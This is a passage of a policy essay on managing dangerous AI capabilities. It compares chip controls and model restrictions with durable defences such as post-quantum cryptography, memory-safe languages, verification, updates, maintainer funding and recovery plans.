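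A Chinese ban on publication would lengthen the diffusion lag, but a permanent restriction requires every capable developer to comply every year. If two developers can build a model with a dangerous ability, and each has a 5% chance a year of publishing it or having its weights stolen, the chance that the ability stays contained for ten years is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With ten such developers, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. As models with the ability become cheaper to build, more developers can build them.

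### A frontier target

Governments have a better chance of keeping control of the most advanced models at any given time. Each new generation has so far needed more chips than the last, so the number of companies to watch stays small even as older abilities spread. Toner is open to using chip controls and firmware for this purpose, including to verify an agreement between the United States and China, but she expects firmware to do little against terrorists.

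Control of chips could restrict access to frontier AI for many years, but it depends on conditions that might change. Frontier models would have to keep needing enormous clusters of chips, and some researchers doubt they will. The companies and countries that lead in chipmaking would have to keep their lead. The US and Chinese governments would also have to want control at the same time, unless one of them could deny the other enough chips to compete.

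Successful oversight would let governments anticipate new dangers and might let them delay those dangers, but it would not keep attackers from getting abilities that frontier models had a year earlier. If governments also kept rivals from catching up so quickly, defenders would have more time. Chip controls had not achieved this for hacking by late 2026, since open-weight models were still only four to seven months behind the frontier.

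### A fixed-capability target

Permanently blocking access to a dangerous ability is much harder than delaying it, and requires more surveillance each year. At first, inspectors need to watch only the companies with the largest clusters. Within months, they also need to watch smaller developers in every country, the sites that distribute models, and the cloud companies that rent out chips. They would then need to know what the cloud companies' customers were running, because customers can use an ordinary number of chips for either a harmless model or a dangerous one.

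Once a dangerous model can run on a gaming computer, restricting access would require monitoring private homes. Governments could search computers for forbidden files or require every new chip to block unapproved models, but older chips would stay in use unless governments confiscated them. The files are also easy to hide, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

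Some abilities may be exceptions. If an attack needed thousands of chips running for weeks, chip controls could keep it out of most people's reach for much longer. Abilities that depend on secret data that no published model was trained on might also stay restricted. But hacking does not seem to be an exception, since GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June directive meets all three criteria. It responded to a possible jailbreak, cut off hundreds of millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and came as a private letter.

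Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the powers needed to enforce non-proliferation would keep expanding. A government would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish or where they travel. The next technology with dangerous uses would prompt demands for the same controls. They want anyone who proposes such powers to say in advance what the limits would be.

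Governments have overreached in this way before. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, sought a way to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action undid most of this, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. A lasting ban would have weakened everyone's defences. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that societies have sometimes accepted new powers, as when terrorist bombings with dynamite led to more FBI surveillance.

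The worry about surveillance applies much more to oversight of a fixed level of capability than to oversight of the frontier, because overseeing the frontier does not require a government to watch more people every year. Some advocates of non-proliferation would accept even intrusive surveillance to prevent an attack that could kill millions. Their argument would be stronger if the surveillance could work, but it would have to find every copy of a model in every country.

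Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo a restriction, and that the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. In the power-grid example, the chance of a successful attack within ten years is 67% if a restriction holds for five years and then fails with no defence in place. The chance is 43% if there is no restriction but engineers finish a defence a year after the ability spreads, and 26% if they build the defence while the restriction holds.

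## What durable protection requires

Once a dangerous ability has spread, people's safety depends on how well potential targets can withstand its misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes a chain of events in which a developer builds an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, an attack succeeds and damage follows. Oversight of models acts on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, reducing the harm an ability causes without changing who has it. The paper compares this with climate policy, where cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world are separate jobs. It cites an OECD estimate that preparation gets 27% of climate finance.

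Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience on similar grounds. A model that writes an email cannot distinguish a user who is selling something from one who is stealing passwords, so they would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as in mail filters and browsers.

Some defences of this kind last much longer than others. A protection is durable to the extent that it passes five tests:

1. It works whichever model the attacker uses.
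2. It does not weaken as models improve, or people renew it faster than it weakens.
3. It reaches the worst-defended targets.
4. It survives one company or country refusing to take part.
5. It is cheap and tolerable enough for people to keep it.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

AI makes defenders stronger as well as attackers, so it is not obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this question with simple models of conflict. In one of them, a program contains *N* flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If attackers spend *A* units and defenders spend *D*, with neither above *N*, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is

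*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

Suppose the program has ten flaws and both sides spend the same amount. If each finds two flaws, the attackers have, on average, 1.6 that the defenders missed. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, because the number of flaws is finite and defenders eventually find nearly all of them.

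Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. With less investment, there must be gaps the attacker can use. And the attack must do real harm if it succeeds at even one point, but fail if it succeeds at none.

The model assumes that defenders fix what they find, but by November 2026 volunteer projects had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. If both sides found all ten flaws and defenders fixed 12% of them, attackers would still have 8.8 to use. Better search tools would then help attackers far more than defenders until repairs get faster.

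Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so defenders must find and fix them faster than they appear. But defenders benefit if they and attackers tend to find the same flaws, which is likely when both use similar models. A software company could therefore search its code with the open-weight models that attackers use, as well as with the best model it can get.

A defender can also make *N* smaller. If a better programming language had prevented seven of the ten flaws, attackers who spent the same amount as defenders would have at most 0.75 flaws to themselves on average, instead of 2.5. Preventing flaws helps at every level of investment, even when defenders don't find the remaining flaws before attackers do.

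### Why each test matters

A safeguard inside a model fails the first test because an attacker can choose another model. Repairing a program and screening DNA orders both pass. A repaired program resists an attack whether the attacker used Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro or no AI at all.

Renewal matters because a small yearly loss of strength adds up. In the invented power-grid example, new control software cut the yearly hazard from 0.20 to 0.04. If the hazard stayed at 0.04, the chance of a successful attack within ten years would be 33%. If better models raised the hazard by 30% a year until it was back at 0.20, the chance would be 73%. If engineers restored the software to full strength every two years, the chance would fall to 37%.

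Attackers look for gaps. In 1940 Germany went round the Maginot Line, the fortifications on France's eastern border, because France had not extended it along the border with Belgium. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time against 90 well-defended hospitals and 50% of the time against ten others. An attacker who picks at random succeeds 5.9% of the time, but one who knows which hospitals are weak succeeds half the time, and improving the other 90 does not lower that rate. Weak targets matter less against a spy who wants one particular ministry's files than against criminals who will take money from anyone.

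A protection that needs everyone's consent is fragile, which is why permanent restriction is so hard to maintain. A hospital that replaces its old equipment keeps the benefit even if a foreign developer publishes a model. But the hospital is still exposed to its suppliers' mistakes, so few protections are completely independent of what others do.

People also have to keep paying for protection when nothing seems to be happening. If a government has to renew a protection's budget every year, and each renewal has a 10% chance of failing, the protection has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Measures built into products by default don't need yearly renewal. Adaptation has an advantage here over restrictions on models, because it doesn't stop students and scientists from using the models.

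Some of these tests matter more than others. A measure that depends on the attacker's choice of model, or that weakens without renewal, can at best delay misuse. One that leaves some targets unprotected may still give everyone else lasting protection.

### Attacks that favour the attacker throughout

Some attacks may favour the attacker however much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that defends itself with missiles. If the attacker fires *A* missiles, the defender fires *D* interceptors, each interceptor hits its target with probability *P*, and each missile that gets through hits the ship with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

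*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

Suppose interceptors work 80% of the time and every missile that gets through hits. Two missiles hit the ship if it fires ten interceptors at ten missiles, and 20 hit if it fires a hundred at a hundred. The ship cannot fire enough interceptors to stop every missile, because some miss and too many would get in each other's way.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is more optimistic about new technology in general, partly because the rate of deaths in conflict shows no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply, points out that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to attack. A weapon could make mass murder much easier and leave the death rate unchanged for decades, until someone used it.

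Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and phishing for later work. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password or running a harmful program, seems not to meet their conditions. There is no fixed list of lies to discover and block, and a better model can always write more convincing ones. Training staff to spot them is therefore a losing strategy, at least if it is the only defence.

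But a defender can make an attacker's skill at writing matter less. In early 2017 Google began to require its staff to log in with a physical security key, which works only on the genuine website, so a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password still can't log in. In 2018 Google said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the change. A better-written message doesn't get around the key, although one that persuades someone to transfer money would still work.

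Pathogens may call for the same approach, since clean air and respirators can protect against many airborne viruses without a new vaccine for each. If nobody can change the contest, defenders can still try to limit the damage afterwards or keep attackers from something they need besides a model, such as materials. For an attack that allows neither, restricting models may be the only protection, even if it is temporary. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep restrictions for some dangers, but not a reason to expect them to last.

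### Replacing the internet's cryptography

The largest current attempt at durable protection is the effort to replace today's public-key cryptography. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use this cryptography to agree on a secret key that no eavesdropper can work out, and the browser uses it to check a digital signature that proves the bank is genuine. Most systems have done this with RSA or elliptic curves, which are secure only while nobody can quickly solve certain mathematical problems, and a large quantum computer could do so.

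In 2024, NIST therefore published replacements called post-quantum standards. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody knows a practical way to solve these problems at the sizes the standards use, even with a quantum computer.

AI has now added a second reason to switch. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming mistake will not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies promptly told the US government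 and are withholding their methods. They also promised stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The companies did not name the weak algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected the clues that were public a day earlier. After a briefing, the head of Cloudflare advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's new guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Neither claim is confirmed, but Valsorda's inference shows why such a secret is hard to keep, since officials cannot tell people which cryptography to remove first without hinting at what is weak.

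On 2 December, the NSA and two other government agencies had already urged industry to upgrade quickly, though they said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Deadlines for replacing quantum-vulnerable encryption have moved earlier several times. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an executive order in June replaced a government-wide target of 2035 with deadlines at the end of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems. The order also covers some contractors, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the dates for national security purchases and for Google. NIST's timetable dates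 from October. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains when NIST begins to discourage the old algorithms, and *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it forbids them after 2035.

| Who has to switch | Date |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
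| Google | 2029 |
| Important federal systems, for agreeing on keys | End of 2030 |
| Important federal systems, for signatures | End of 2031 |
| Anyone following NIST's standards | RSA and elliptic curves discouraged after 2030, forbidden after 2035 |

The last row may soon be out of date. In December, NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up, and Soghoian reports that the agency promised a faster timetable.

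Even the new dates are late if AI-found attacks spread as fast as hacking skills have, since four to seven months after the joint statement would be early April to early July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would have finished or nearly finished by then, but federal agencies would have about three and a half years to go. The comparison is rough because open-weight developers may need longer to match the unreleased models that made the discoveries, while a foreign intelligence service might already know of the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

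### AI-found attacks on the replacements

The replacements must also withstand attacks found by AI. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a further standard. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a human researcher, found it in about 60 hours. CyberScoop reported that the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so keys would have to double in size to restore it. For the smallest version, the estimated work needed to recover a key falls from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). The two larger versions remain impractical to attack.

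HAWK's designers withdrew it before any production system used it, so nobody had to replace anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good" at breaking ciphers (quoted in Willison, 2026). Organisations are choosing new algorithms anyway, and the algorithms that survive will deserve more confidence. Green made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that public-key cryptography relies on. Public-key cryptography would then have no replacement, and people would have to share secret keys some other way before they could communicate securely.

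On 30 November, Anthropic published a result closer to the standards in use, a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices. These lattices have a regular pattern that makes cryptography more efficient, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use them. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, using the algorithm against either standard would take a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical.

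Designers usually respond to a weakening cipher by enlarging its keys, but this will be a poor way to restore security if researchers make the new attack practical, which they have not yet done. If breaking a key of size *n* takes 2*ⁿ* steps, doubling *n* from 100 to 200 multiplies the attacker's work by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The new algorithm is "quasi-polynomial", which means its running time grows much more slowly, for example as *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. At that rate, the same doubling multiplies the work by only about 20,000.

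CIRG expects the attack to improve, though not necessarily enough to threaten the standards. Otto reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of both over the long run. Doubts about structured lattices predate these results. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would still base security on ideal lattices, which have even more structure than the lattices in the standards. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for them.

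CIRG still recommends switching to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. It also recommends that organisations prepare to switch again by building systems that let them replace algorithms quickly (crypto-agility), and that NIST standardise more designs based on different mathematics. NIST already has a signature standard based on hash functions, and in 2025 it chose a backup for ML-KEM based on error-correcting codes.

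CIRG also encourages hybrids, in which an attacker has to break two schemes at once. If each had a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. But the most common hybrid on the web pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. If the unconfirmed reports about elliptic curves are right, that half of the hybrid may already be weaker than its designers intended, leaving users to depend mostly on ML-KEM.

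### Stolen data and slow migration

New cryptography does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. Suppose a hospital sends medical records that should stay private for 25 years. It finishes switching to new encryption at the end of 2030, and an eavesdropper learns to break the old encryption in 2033. The eavesdropper can then read everything he recorded up to the end of 2030, including records that should have stayed private until 2055. Patients cannot change their medical histories the way they could change an exposed password. Finishing the switch in mid-2027 would have protected three and a half more years of messages, but nothing sent earlier.

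By contrast, an attacker who breaks a signature scheme in 2033 can forge signatures from then on but cannot go back and impersonate a bank in 2030. It therefore makes sense to replace the methods for agreeing on keys first, as the federal deadlines require.

The switch to post-quantum encryption can be quick where a few companies control both ends of a connection. By October 2025, more than half of human web traffic through Cloudflare already used post-quantum key agreement, because browser makers and hosting companies had turned it on for everyone. The switch is much slower for equipment that is hard to update. A security executive whom Otto interviewed expects the greatest difficulty at critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes many of the same places, such as hospitals and water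 treatment plants, as targets.

Soghoian warns that a rushed switch will cost much more than a planned one and could take down important systems. A failed upgrade can shut down a hospital's network, just as an attack can.

Replacing cryptography therefore does well on some of the tests and badly on others. The new algorithms protect a message whichever model an attacker uses. They may weaken as models improve, but organisations that build in crypto-agility can replace them. A country that refuses to switch mainly exposes itself, although a connection is only protected if both ends support the new method. The change is easy to keep because it costs most people little and they don't notice it. Its main failure is that it reaches the worst-defended organisations last. It also blocks only one route to a breach. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* cites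 IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches.

### Structural fixes to software

Most attacks on computers exploit mistakes in software or in how people run it, and no single standard can replace all the software and practices involved. The scores in the table are judgements of how some of the main candidates do on the five tests. The table omits the test of whether a protection works whichever model the attacker uses, because all the candidates pass it.

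| Measure | Keeps up with better models | Reaches the worst defended | Survives a refusal | Likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Yes, for one large class of flaws | Slowly, as old software retires | Yes | Yes |
| Formally verified software | Yes, for whatever the proof covers | Only where someone pays for it | Yes | Yes, if the software rarely changes |
| Automatic updates | Only if fixes arrive before attacks | Not old or industrial equipment | Mostly | Yes, unless updates cause too many failures |
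| Paid maintainers | While the funding continues | Yes, for neglected shared software | Yes, if others cover the cost | Uncertain |
| Tested recovery plans | Yes, for damage that people can undo | Only with outside help | Yes | Uncertain, because drills are easy to skip |

Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent certain memory mistakes that an attacker could use to take control of a computer. In 2020 Google attributed about 70% of the serious flaws in its Chrome browser to such mistakes. Companies can benefit without rewriting all their old code, which tends to become safer anyway as people find its flaws. Google wrote most new code for its Android phone system in memory-safe languages, and the share of Android's flaws that came from memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

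Software companies would pay for this as part of writing new code, and might recover some of the cost by having fewer flaws to fix. A large product needs about five years to achieve a result like Android's. Old shared components that no company owns could go unrewritten for decades unless governments or large users pay for the work.

In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, and a computer checks each step. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers in Australia verified in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take some 2,300 person-years. A verified program can still fail if its specification is wrong or incomplete, or if the hardware has faults.

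Until recently, that expense limited verification to aircraft, military systems and a few other uses. AI may change this. NSA said on 2 December that frontier models had solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and a model that can do so may also be able to write long proofs about programs. A computer can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it, so defenders could safely use any model to write the proofs. Governments and makers of critical equipment would be most likely to pay for this at first. Small components, such as the software that handles encryption keys, might take a year or two to verify, and whole operating systems much longer.

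Automatic updates shorten the patch gap without relying on users to act. Manufacturers pay for them and pass the cost on in the price. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to provide security updates for a product's supported life, normally at least five years. New products can have automatic updates within one design cycle, but a factory may keep its machines for 20 years. Updates can also cause failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Manufacturers can limit such failures by sending an update to a small share of devices first, though this gives attackers more time to exploit the original flaw on the others.

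Paying maintainers addresses the bottleneck Project Glasswing exposed. Volunteers still had about 4,460 reported flaws to patch in November 2026. If one paid maintainer could deal with two a week, the backlog would take about 48 years of work and cost just under $10 million at $200,000 a year. A hundred people could finish in five or six months, once they had learned the code. The pace and salary are invented, and some of the reports are wrong, but the sum is small for the companies that rely on this software.

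Funding is difficult because every company benefits if another one pays. Before 2014, the encryption library OpenSSL protected much of the web on about $2,000 a year in donations. More money arrived only after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw that, as Soghoian recalls, let attackers read keys and passwords from a server's memory. Public funding avoids this problem, and Germany already pays maintainers through its Sovereign Tech Agency. New funding can help within months, but it has to continue because the software keeps changing.

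Recovery plans limit the damage from attacks that succeed. If a successful attack shuts down a hospital's systems for 20 days once every five years, the hospital loses an average of four days a year. A plan that restores the systems in two days cuts the average to 0.4 days. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but staff restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. A better AI model would not have helped the hackers prevent that manual recovery.

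An untested plan may fail when it is needed. In 2017 the NotPetya attack wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk, including nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana, only because a power cut had disconnected it. The company then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Maersk could have guaranteed a surviving copy by keeping one offline. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes the Five Eyes agencies' advice that leaders should be confident their controls "will perform during a real incident".

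An organisation can write and test a basic plan within months, and it has to repeat the test every year or so. Large companies can pay for this themselves, and insurers could make it a condition of cover. Small hospitals and water companies often cannot spare the staff. Because other people suffer most of the harm when these organisations fail, governments have the best reason to pay for their plans and tests, and could share one recovery team and a stock of spare equipment among many of them.
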